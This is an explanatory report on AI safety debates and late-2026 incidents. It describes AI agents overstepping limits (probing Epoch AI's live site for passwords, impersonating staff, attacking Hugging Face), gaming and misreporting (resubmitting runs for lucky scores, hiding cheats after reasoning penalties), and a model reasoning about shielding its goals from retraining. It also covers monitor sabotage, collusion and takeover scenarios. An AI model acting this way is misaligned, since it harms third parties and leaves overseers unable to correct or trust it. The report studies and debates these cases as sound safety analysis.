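If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, the silent ones roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46 for every 100 shortcuts the model originally took. In a comparable run where the penalty could not reach the reasoning, the model kept mentioning cheats about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the change. The model need not have planned to hide anything, since training penalised it for writing certain sentences. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model, and at the end the model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, use the case to explain why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. When visible cheating falls, the model may be cheating less, or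 developers may be seeing less of it.

The safety lab Apollo Research reported in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (October 2026) that GLM-5.3 occasionally considers, without prompting, how its actions in training will shape later models. It seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted, but Apollo warned that a model could use the same reasoning to preserve bad goals. More training, the usual remedy for a wrong goal, would then be less reliable, because the model could choose its answers to avoid being changed.

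It is hard to know how much such reasoning affects what a model does. OpenAI found that late in one kind of training, its models' reasoning about tests became so elaborate that researchers could not easily tell whether a model thought it was being tested. A model might also recognise a safety test but wrongly conclude that the testers wanted it to follow dangerous instructions. GLM-5.3's reasoning shows that a present-day model can think of protecting goals from training, but not that it could succeed, or that it would do so for a goal its developers opposed.

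### When models behave well

Google also gave Gemini 4 Argon opportunities to sabotage the systems that monitor it. Dragan and Popa report that it did not take them, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. The lack of sabotage is good news, because if an AI disabled its monitors, people would lose their chance of noticing anything else it did.

A clean record in tests cannot show that the true failure rate is zero. If a model behaves well in 1,000 independent tests, a standard statistical rule puts the highest plausible failure rate at about 3 in 1,000. At that rate, a company running 30,000 agents could expect about 90 failures. A model may also behave differently because it suspects a test. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* found that this suspicion sometimes made earlier Gemini models safer and sometimes made them less safe. Tests can therefore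 hide the danger or exaggerate it. In one case, a model decided that the researchers were testing its skill at deception and that it ought to pass.

Gemini 4 Argon did much worse in another test. 凤凰网's *谷歌Gemini 4 Argon安全测试失控* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes an experiment in which the safety company Trajectory Labs told about 40 agents never to stop or give up, and asked them for the official answers to mathematics questions that did not exist. The agents began probing the real website of Epoch AI, the research institute that runs the relevant benchmark, for passwords and other confidential data. When Epoch AI opened a channel for them to contact its staff, they sent 487 messages in three hours and posed as Epoch employees in some of them. Trajectory Labs then moved the experiment to a copy of the site, but some agents noticed and returned to the real one.

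The two results are compatible. A model may have no inclination to attack its monitors and still break rules under enough pressure to complete a task. Trajectory Labs applied heavy pressure, with an impossible request and an order never to give up, so its experiment does not show how often agents would break rules in ordinary use. But people do give agents impossible tasks by accident, as happened in OpenAI's test.

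### AI systems as safety researchers

If AI systems could do safety research, methods of control might keep pace with capabilities, and some people see this as a reason to delay spending on safety. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) studied ten common faults, including deception, flattery and power seeking, in open models with a few billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Five automated researchers built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on one chip, looked at the score and tried again.

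The best-scoring method for each fault also improved results on a test that the AI researchers had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Separately, 28 human safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method. On all seven faults that both groups worked on, the AI researchers beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. This comparison favours the AI, since the people could not test and revise their ideas, while the AI's result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But the AI cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 an hour for the people.

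Chen and colleagues also let a weaker model help align a stronger one, a step that people would have to repeat in a chain of overseers. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours preparing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% in an automated audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full training. This is impressive, but the two models were close in capability, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the gap is large.

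The AI researchers also cheated. A monitor caught them in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in most of these they resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score. In a few cases the AI tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported depended on cheating, but they warn that their AI researchers were not trying hard to avoid detection.

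The approach works only when there is a score to improve, and some of the most important faults are too rare or too new for anyone to have built a test for them. Somebody then has to judge which research is worth doing. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton measured this judgement by asking models to choose the better of two safety proposals. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Random guessing would average 50%, and with so few pairs it would reach 60% a few times in a hundred. In November, Sarah Wang's *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* repeated the test with three newer models and found that two scored near chance and one below it.

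With so few pairs, a score slightly below chance may be bad luck, and even people often disagreed with the labels. But newer models showed no improvement on this test, though they had become much better at mathematics and programming in those months. Present systems seem able to take over the parts of safety research where a computer can check the answer. For the rest, people would have to check the AI's judgement, which is already difficult.

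### Warnings or ordinary faults?

Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the attack a major warning shot and fears it may be the last clear one. Six months earlier, a typical publicly known cheat involved one agent editing a test or opening a file of answers. In July, more than a thousand agents pursued shared plans over several days. Cotra thinks another jump of this size could lead agents to set up a hidden operation inside an AI company, and expects them to be able to do this within about six months. They could then tamper with the monitoring and recruit newer models while the company handed the agents more of its work. She says that, compared with the earlier cheats, the attack feels "more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover.

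That percentage is an impression rather than a measurement. The agents never managed to fool the scorer, and they left tens of thousands of messages for investigators to read. Cotra replies that they were hardly trying to hide from people and could have hidden much better if they had tried. She is right that their carelessness is poor evidence of how well a group of agents could hide if it wanted to.

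Research on training gives another reason to treat small faults as warnings. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found that models that learned to cheat on programming tasks in training went on to misbehave in unrelated ways. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom from the UK AI Security Institute, reports some of the same effect outside a company's own training system. A developer who ignores cheating on tests may therefore end up with a model that misbehaves in other ways.

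The other view is that July's attack was an engineering failure with causes that engineers can remove. The test contained impossible tasks, the agents shared a software store that did not keep users apart, and they could reach the internet. One reader of Cotra's essay asked why OpenAI had not run the test on isolated computers. Another suggested that the agents were simply trying very hard to complete their task, and that sending messages and hiding information helped them do it. That explanation is plausible, but it is also close to what Bostrom's idea of instrumental convergence predicts.

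There is evidence that developers can reduce such behaviour. In December 2026 the safety company Gray Swan published a comparison of how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios, each run repeatedly. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports a rate of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. This gap suggests that making models more capable does not inevitably make them cheat. But 0.8% of 30,000 agents is still 240, and Vaid's experiments show how quickly one accepted cheat can change the behaviour of the other agents.

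The engineering view also assumes that people will find the faults. OpenAI found one in early July only because the agents' traffic crashed a system. After the tests restarted, the fix kept the agents from communicating for about a day. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

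Containment failures in today's AI agents are probably a better guide to superintelligence than good behaviour is. A far more capable system could get through any barrier that today's agents can, if it tried. Developers could build stronger barriers, though, so the attack shows only that one company failed to contain its agents. Good behaviour is a less reliable guide because, as MIRI warns, it may last only while a system is weak. A superintelligence also might not share the bad habits of present agents, which developers have already reduced in some models.

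Researchers could try to tell warnings from ordinary faults by looking at what happens after a repair. Suppose developers train a model not to cheat, and its more capable successors then misbehave less, even in ways nobody trained them to avoid and when the evidence available to them suggests that nobody is watching. That would favour the engineering view. If misconduct fell only on familiar tests, or returned in less visible forms with each new generation, the warnings would deserve much more weight. Chen and colleagues took a small step towards such a check with their hidden tests, but did not examine whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks.

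Researchers could also test agents' motives by changing one condition at a time. They could tell the agents that a task is impossible, or that nobody will read their transcripts, and see whether they still try to break in. If the agents stopped once there was no score to gain, they were probably pursuing the score. It would be much more worrying if they kept gathering access. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents and investigate the motives behind the worst ones and the training that produced those motives. Investigating the July attack this way will be difficult because OpenAI has deactivated the model responsible for most of it and restricted its own researchers' access.

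## Why do some experts expect advanced AI to stay controllable?

Some researchers know about these failures and still expect people to keep control of far more capable systems. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave the best-known defence of this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They see AI as a major technology, comparable to electricity and the internet. They call it "normal" because they think it is a tool that people can and should control, without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

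### Intelligence and power

Narayanan and Kapoor think that people who talk about superintelligence confuse intelligence with power, the ability to change one's surroundings. Modern humans are biologically similar to their distant ancestors, but they can alter the planet's climate because they have better tools and more knowledge. An AI could likewise be extremely capable but have little power if nobody connected it to anything important. People who fear superintelligence mostly see little hope of keeping power from capable systems, and hope that alignment will stop those systems from misusing it. Narayanan and Kapoor would focus on keeping power from the systems in the first place.

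These experts also doubt that AI will outclass people who use AI. They think few real tasks are like chess, where a machine's speed is decisive and a human partner adds almost nothing. Where a task does need superhuman speed, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts and people run the overall system. As a test of this view, they predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

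In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens replies that these predictions have already failed or soon will. The prediction about forecasting has not failed yet, but the trend is against it. In a comparison run by the forecasting site Metaculus, a team of the ten best bots tied with ten professional forecasters in 2026, after clearly trailing them in 2025.

Comparing an AI to people assisted by AI is reassuring only if the assistants are trustworthy. If the most capable systems had all learned similar wrong goals, a person who asked one to check another would not get independent advice. The argument therefore assumes that people already control at least some very capable systems.

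### Slow adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to arrive over decades, even if the technology itself improves quickly. After researchers invent a method, somebody has to turn it into a product, and then hospitals, banks and factories have to change how they work. Electric power barely raised measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings around production lines before they gained much from it. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself, but a similar cycle of practice and improvement took over two decades for self-driving cars because mistakes on the road can kill people.

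Organisations also have good reasons for caution. One company's tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, looked accurate in the company's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it partly relied on doctors' diagnoses.

On this view, ordinary caution would also catch an AI with a badly wrong goal. If a robot told to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they let it run a factory. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception, in which an AI behaves well only until it has enough power, as an engineering problem. Developers can look for signs of deception by examining a system's internals and by using other AI systems.

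These experts also expect the market to help by rewarding caution. Among companies developing self-driving cars, the cautious Waymo did best, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They admit that the market did not reward caution in social media, where it is much harder to prove that a product caused a particular harm. Harm would be similarly hard to trace to an AI that hid its misconduct.

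Oliviahelens objects that even if AI's effects are gradual at first, that does not make it continuous with earlier technologies. The attack on Hugging Face raises a more specific doubt about how much protection slow adoption gives. It protects a hospital that has not yet bought an AI system, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was still testing them, so the attack did not depend on Hugging Face adopting them.

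### Control without alignment

Narayanan and Kapoor think people pay too much attention to two extreme kinds of control. One is to align an AI and then trust its judgement. The other is to have a person approve every action, but they expect that people would end up approving actions without checking them, or that such systems would be outcompeted by cheaper, less safe ones. They prefer methods from older kinds of engineering. A company can give an agent access only to what its task requires, a rule known in computer security as *least privilege*. It can install circuit breakers that stop the agent when a measurement passes a limit, and design its systems so that people can reverse what the agent does. It can also use a simpler, more reliable AI to monitor a more capable one.

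In September 2025, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard". They sounded less confident a year later in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026). They say there that known methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but that controlling AI agents is not a solved problem. They now think people will be able to control more capable agents only by investing enough in control. They also admit that they paid too little attention to dangers during development and testing, were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve in fields such as cybersecurity.

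Narayanan and Kapoor still hold their main position and think that extra work on control would prevent more incidents than extra work on alignment. They also see the attack as evidence that trouble arrives gradually, because the agents became notorious while they were still bad at hiding their tracks and far from causing serious harm. Cotra's point that the agents had hardly tried to hide from people weakens this evidence. But a warning did come well before a catastrophe, as Narayanan and Kapoor would have expected.

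Their concession about companies matters more, because least privilege does not help if the developer forgets to apply it. The claim that control is feasible therefore depends partly on how AI companies behave. Narayanan and Kapoor have also said they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk at a machine-learning conference in July, Narayanan (2026) called their framework correct "unless and until" something like that happens. If AI improved itself rapidly, people could have little time between the first visible failure and the point when they could no longer correct the system. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many limits on an AI's power lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. That is true of slow hospital procurement, but less true of computer security, which a more capable system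 may be able to break.

### LeCun's guardrails

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for work on the neural networks behind today's AI. He has since left Meta to start a company, AMI Labs. Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that he considers large language models a dead end. He wants to build "world models", which predict what would happen if a system took a given action.

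LeCun has argued for several years that an AI system that plans with a world model could be controllable by design. Its developers would give it an objective and a set of guardrails. Before acting, it would use the world model to predict the results of many plans, discard any predicted to break a guardrail, and carry out the remaining plan that best served the objective. A household robot might have a guardrail against moving a knife quickly near a person, and no request from its owner could override it. Language models have no such built-in check, so developers can only train them to make bad answers less likely.

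This design would avoid one source of goal misgeneralization, because engineers would write the objective instead of hoping that training produced it. But they could still write the wrong one. An agent rewarded for seeing few dry plants can satisfy its objective perfectly by putting a bucket over its head. The guardrails also depend on the world model's predictions. A rule about knives involves only distances and speeds, but "never harm people" would require the system to predict almost every possible consequence of its actions. A better planner would also search more plans, so it would be more likely to find a harmful one that the guardrails don't block.

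LeCun has not changed his mind since the attack on Hugging Face. He told Fortune that he had "zero concerns" about such incidents (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He said the agents were doing exactly what people had asked, inside "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes (closed environments for running programs safely). He is right that the isolation was poor, but nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face, as the agents themselves recognised.

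At an event in Seoul that month, LeCun said that AI development with proper safety standards would be safer than building jets, and repeated that he expects AI to improve gradually. In *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, a Korean news report, 박 (2026) adds his view that today's AI mostly reproduces existing human knowledge, except in mathematics and software. Software is a large exception, since an agent needs software skills to break out of a sandbox. LeCun's design also offers no protection against the agents that the leading companies are building now, because they are not using it. For language models, he relies on further training and better sandboxes.

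### Direct access to an AI's internals

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued in 2023 that AI developers are much better placed to influence their systems than parents or employers are to influence people. Parents and employers can act only from outside, with arguments, rewards and punishments, while training acts directly on an AI's internals. After each batch of examples, the training procedure calculates whether a small increase or decrease in each of perhaps billions of internal numbers would improve the score. It then adjusts all of them together, which nobody can do to a brain. Developers can also copy an AI, put it in the same situation a thousand times with small variations, and go back to an earlier version if they dislike the result. Belrose and Pope put the risk of human extinction from AI at only 1%, according to *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*, a reply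 by the researcher Steven Byrnes.

Another reply, *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"*, objects that having all the numbers is very different from understanding them, and that research on what they mean is slow. Pope answered that his argument was about how precisely training can change a system, which does not require anyone to understand the numbers.

Byrnes was unsure which AI systems Belrose and Pope had in mind. He was very optimistic about language models not much smarter than the smartest people, but he worried about systems far beyond that level. Belrose replied that their argument did not depend on language models and would apply wherever developers train a system in this direct way.

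Direct training is powerful, but as with the coin agent, it cannot separate goals that earn the same reward. An AI whose goal is to make its overseer happy will behave like one whose only goal is to get her to press a thumbs-up button, until the second AI gets a chance to press the button itself. Belrose and Pope's argument is therefore most convincing for faults that developers can measure. For example, Chen and colleagues' automated researchers reduced all ten faults they had a test for.

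Pope has also criticised the idea of a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly spread to new fields but its good behaviour does not. Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI* reports that his essay won a $50,000 prize in 2023. People who expect such a turn often point to humans, who went from living like other apes to exploring space in a very short time by evolution's standards. Pope argues that early humans lost most of what they had learned when they died, and that progress accelerated once culture let each generation build on the last. AI developers already train their systems on humanity's accumulated knowledge, so he expects no similar jump. This is a good reply to the comparison with evolution, but a jump could have other causes, such as AI systems taking over AI research.

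### Many services instead of one agent

The engineer Eric Drexler proposed in 2019 that people could have superintelligent abilities without building a superintelligent agent. Companies would develop many separate services, each performing a limited task with limited time and resources. One service might design a drug and another look for side effects, while people decided whether to make it. Neither service would need long-term goals or knowledge of the wider project. Drexler thought services could also do AI research, so AI could keep improving without any single machine improving itself.

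He expected services like these to emerge from ordinary commercial development. *Keep The Future Human* makes a similar case for "Tool AI", arguing that such tools could provide almost everything people want from AGI, but that people would have to choose not to build uncontrollable AGI. Recent events fit this second view better. AI companies now sell long-running agents because customers save time when an AI does a whole job. Narayanan and Kapoor foresaw that people would be tempted to hand over work this way, but expected the extra danger to discourage them.

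Separate systems can also collude. Each of OpenAI's agents had a small task, yet hundreds of them cooperated in attacking Hugging Face. Drexler had considered collusion and suggested preventing it by using systems that differ in training, information and aims. Almost all the agents in the attack ran on the same model, so it is a poor test of his remedy, but it does show that dividing work among many agents does not by itself prevent collusion.

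Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the Next Intelligence Explosion*, also reject the idea that a single mind will bootstrap itself to godlike intelligence, and expect advanced AI to be plural and social. If they are right, developers would have to consider how systems behave together, even if each were safe on its own. Having many systems would make control easier if they exposed one another's misconduct, and harder if they copied it, as Vaid's agents often did.

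### Would a superintelligence have a reason to remove people?

The economist Joshua Gans focuses more on why a superintelligence would attack people than on how they would restrain it. Some people he met at a conference on the economics of AI feared that it would kill everyone to protect itself. Gans finds this fear hard to reconcile with the reason people refuse to slow AI development, which is that AI is too valuable. If people value a machine that much, they have no reason to threaten it, and it has no need to kill them. In his view, the danger would arise only if the machine stopped being economically useful.

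But a machine could have other motives. An AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible might take the land and energy people need even if nobody had ever threatened it. A farmer who ploughs a field full of mice is not acting in self-defence either. If a machine had no regard for people, it would gain from removing them whenever

resources freed + threat removed > people's usefulness to the machine + expected cost of the attempt.

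Gans gives a reason to think the threat would be small, but the resources could still be worth a great deal. At first, people would probably be very useful to a superintelligence because they run the power stations and chip factories it depends on. An attempt to remove people might well fail, too. Both protections would weaken as machines took over that work.

The threat might not be small either. People can value AI in general and still get rid of a particular system, as OpenAI did when it deactivated the model behind most of the July attack. They may also replace a useful system with a better one, or retrain it. Retraining would threaten a misaligned AI's goals even if the AI continued to run. To remove the motive of self-defence, people would have to want to keep each system much as it was.

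Gans thinks people should take the risk from superintelligence seriously, but he expects the more important dangers to come earlier, when AI is powerful enough for malicious people to do harm with it.

### What the experts disagree about

Koçak and colleagues examined whether optimists and pessimists disagree about facts, causes, forecasts, definitions or values. They took 209 conclusions about existential risk from the Lex Fridman Podcast, 87 of them optimistic and 106 pessimistic, and compared the arguments on the two sides. The conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of 9,182 pairs. They then looked for *root* disagreements, which would remain even if the speakers settled their other differences.

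| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definitions | about 5.5% | about 4% |

Speakers talked most about current facts, but they disagreed about them only half as often as their share of the discussion would suggest. About two thirds of the root disagreements were over causes and forecasts. Ten speakers argued that there is no credible route to superintelligence in the near term, while twelve argued that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals that leave no room for people. Koçak and colleagues describe the main division as "design versus emergence". Optimists tend to see AI as an artefact whose behaviour its makers can anticipate, while pessimists tend to see it as a process that can surprise its makers.

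These results come from the guests of a single podcast, and language models did most of the analysis, though two people checked a sample of thirty speakers. The models also had to infer 42.5% of the premises about values, because people often leave their values unstated. But a separate project, in which opposing experts talked to one another for months and came little closer to agreement, also found that they differed mainly over causes and forecasts.

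Definitions may matter more in written debates than the podcast suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the usual concept of superintelligence as incoherent, and Byrnes could not tell whether Belrose and Pope were discussing the same kind of AI as he was.

LeCun, Cotra, and Kapoor and Narayanan all accept that the agents in the Hugging Face attack broke out of a badly secured test. LeCun blames the sandboxes, Kapoor and Narayanan blame companies for neglecting known control methods, and Cotra is most worried by how well the agents organised themselves. Better security at AI companies would help test these explanations. If more capable agents stayed inside well-built sandboxes year after year, LeCun's confidence would look more reasonable. If agents kept getting out, Kapoor and Narayanan would have to reconsider whether investment in control can keep up with AI capabilities.

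## When might superintelligent AI arrive, and how large do forecasters think the danger is?

Few forecasters estimate when superintelligence itself will arrive. Most instead date an earlier event, such as machines matching people at every task or AI doing AI research without human help. Superintelligence might follow such an event within months or take decades, so we need to know which event a forecast is for to interpret its date.

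For years, the main evidence about AI researchers' expectations came from surveys by AI Impacts, a research group in California. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports on one from October 2023. In it, 2,778 researchers who had recently published at one of six leading venues estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. A year earlier, the 50% date had been 2060. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) also gives 2060, from a separate 2019 survey that used a slightly different definition.

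These dates depend heavily on the wording. Some respondents were asked when every *occupation* would be fully automatable, and their 50% date was 2116. That is almost 70 years after the 2047 date for tasks, although the two should be close because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. The question format also mattered. Researchers who were asked to name the year in which machines would have a 50% chance of matching people at every task put it 17 years away. Others were asked for the probability by certain fixed years, and their answers implied 34 years. The 2047 date combines both sets of answers.

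Grace and colleagues also asked how likely AI was to become vastly better than people after catching up with them. The median respondent gave a 10% chance of this happening within two years and a 60% chance within thirty. So the typical researcher in 2023 expected superintelligence to take years or decades more.

Each respondent answered one of three questions about human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment":

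| Cause of the catastrophe | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| People's inability to control advanced AI | 10% | 19.4% |

The means are higher because a minority gave very high numbers. In the last row, people who were asked about losing control of AI gave higher numbers than were given for AI catastrophes of any kind. This is odd, because loss of control is only one way AI might cause a catastrophe, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. Naming a cause probably made the danger easier to imagine.

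### Was the survey slanted?

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and that some told respondents to assume that machines would outperform people at everything. The three questions in the table do not include this assumption, but a fourth does. It concerned the long-run effects of such machines, and the median for extremely bad outcomes was also 5%.

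Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher, objected to the influence of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and sees AI as a major threat to humanity. AI Impacts has received money from funders linked to the movement. Weiss-Blatt said that some people in AI think the focus on existential risk comes at the expense of other issues. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that money for this work is easy to find, so she has little reason to please any particular funder. Much of the money goes to respondents, who get $50 each so that people who aren't enthusiasts will also answer. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that funding biases the results, but Weiss-Blatt was also complaining about which questions people choose to ask.

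Only 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted took part. A reader commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suspected that researchers who were not worried about AI had never opened it. Grace answers that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and that about 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Her best evidence is that the median was also 5% among respondents who had thought little or very little about smarter-than-human machines. They had no obvious reason to seek out a survey about AI risk.

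Strongly self-selected groups give very different numbers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of about 50% among the audience at a Harvard event, who answered a similar question before the discussion began. Some of the difference may come from the wording and from two more years of AI progress, but people who choose to spend an evening hearing about AI risk are not a typical sample.

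Other criticisms are harder to answer. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at Hugging Face, pointed out that AI Impacts left out the main conferences on AI ethics. Tim van Erven, who took part in the survey and regretted it, objected that the questions never said how AI would cause extinction. Dietterich doubted that many respondents had carefully analyzed the risk. Grace concedes that the forecasts are unreliable and that nobody can tell how much of the 5% refers to literal extinction. But the forecasts do disprove the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried, which is why she thinks they are still useful.

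### Newer forecasts

AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers again in December 2024. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), by the writer Benjamin Todd, reports that the median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of them in September 2026.

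Some of the shortest forecasts come from the AI Futures Project. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, at which the transition would start in late 2027 and end in mid-2029. By July 2026 they had raised their estimate to about 75%, which would have the transition start in roughly the second half of 2027 and end in late 2028. They expect growth in computing power and staff to slow, which would delay these dates unless research done by AI makes up for it.

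Others forecast when AI will be able to improve itself without people. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2025 that he expected an automated AI researcher by 2028. On 9 November 2026 the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement) that full self-improvement may be less than a year away. The companies' formal assessments are more cautious. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) puts all three GPT-5.6 models below the company's "High" threshold for self-improvement. Anthropic said in June that full self-improvement had not happened but "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*.

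Many of these forecasters are either very worried about AI or in the business of selling it, and both groups may lean towards early dates. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) draws on interviews with 25 leading researchers from companies and universities, who disagreed about when recursive improvement might happen and whether it is possible at all.

### When AI helps to build AI

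Many of the early dates depend on a feedback loop in which better AI gets more research done and the extra research leads to better AI, a modern version of Good's intelligence explosion. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published on 30 November 2026, AI agents already write code, run experiments and sometimes test their own ideas. For now, people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

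A loop like this can speed up or slow down. Suppose the first new generation of AI takes 12 months to develop, and each generation makes research 50% faster. Whether later generations take more or less time to develop depends on how much harder each one is to invent than the last.

| Research needed for each new generation | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same as for the last | 12 months | 8 months | 5.3 months | 3.6 months |
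| 50% more | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Twice as much | 12 months | 16 months | 21 months | 28 months |

In the first row, the times shrink so quickly that any number of generations would fit into three years. That can't happen in practice, because running experiments and making chips both take time. In the last row, AI helps more and more, but progress still slows down because AI's ability to find good ideas improves more slowly than those ideas get harder to find.

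Work that only people can do also limits how much AI can speed up research. If people still had to do a tenth of the work, research could go at most ten times faster, even if AI did the rest instantly.

In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked researchers about the argument that this kind of loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent thought the argument was about as likely as not to be broadly correct, but gave only a 20% chance of explosive progress within two years of machines matching people.

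Even a strong feedback loop, in which AI speeds up AI research, might leave people time to react. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) contrasts a "fast takeoff", Bostrom's term for a jump from human-level AI to superintelligence in minutes or days, with the view that AI will speed up research slightly at first, then modestly, and only later dramatically. On the second view, the jump would take years and people could see it coming. Either view could be right even if human-level AI arrives soon.

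There is now some direct evidence that the loop has started. Mowshowitz summarises a METR report from November 2026 on research at Anthropic. METR estimates that capabilities there are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own work probably caused most of the speedup. METR found no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further.

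Epoch AI's test in October gave less dramatic results. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, gave two models 3,000 hours of chip time each and asked them to invent a better training method. They compared the results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but this fell to 15% after adjusting for how much it slowed training. Even this gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

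Both models repeated almost identical training runs until one scored well by chance, although their reasoning included the point that this would inflate the results. People therefore had to check everything the models reported. Newer models whose training data probably included the human paper did better but still didn't match it, so carrying out a known idea was difficult for them too.

Owen and Bye tested only one invention, and progress since then has been fast. Their result is also consistent with METR's, because engineers can work much faster with an AI that writes code and runs experiments, even if it never has an original idea. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026), Hong, Burnham and Bye gave AI some of the tasks that Epoch's staff do, including planning research projects, and the best models scored 65%. So the feedback loop is real, but people still seem to supply many of the ideas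 and much of the checking. AI's R&D abilities are also becoming harder to measure, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, so the loop could strengthen before outsiders notice.

### How past forecasts turned out

Todd scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and concluded in October 2026 that nearly everyone had underestimated it. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record on political and economic questions, and the general public underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Someone who assumed that whatever they promised within six months would take six to eighteen months would have done well.

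Todd includes his own mistakes, such as his August 2025 prediction that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI had already scored 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had $100 billion by July. Most forecasters were right, however, that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or the economy as a whole.

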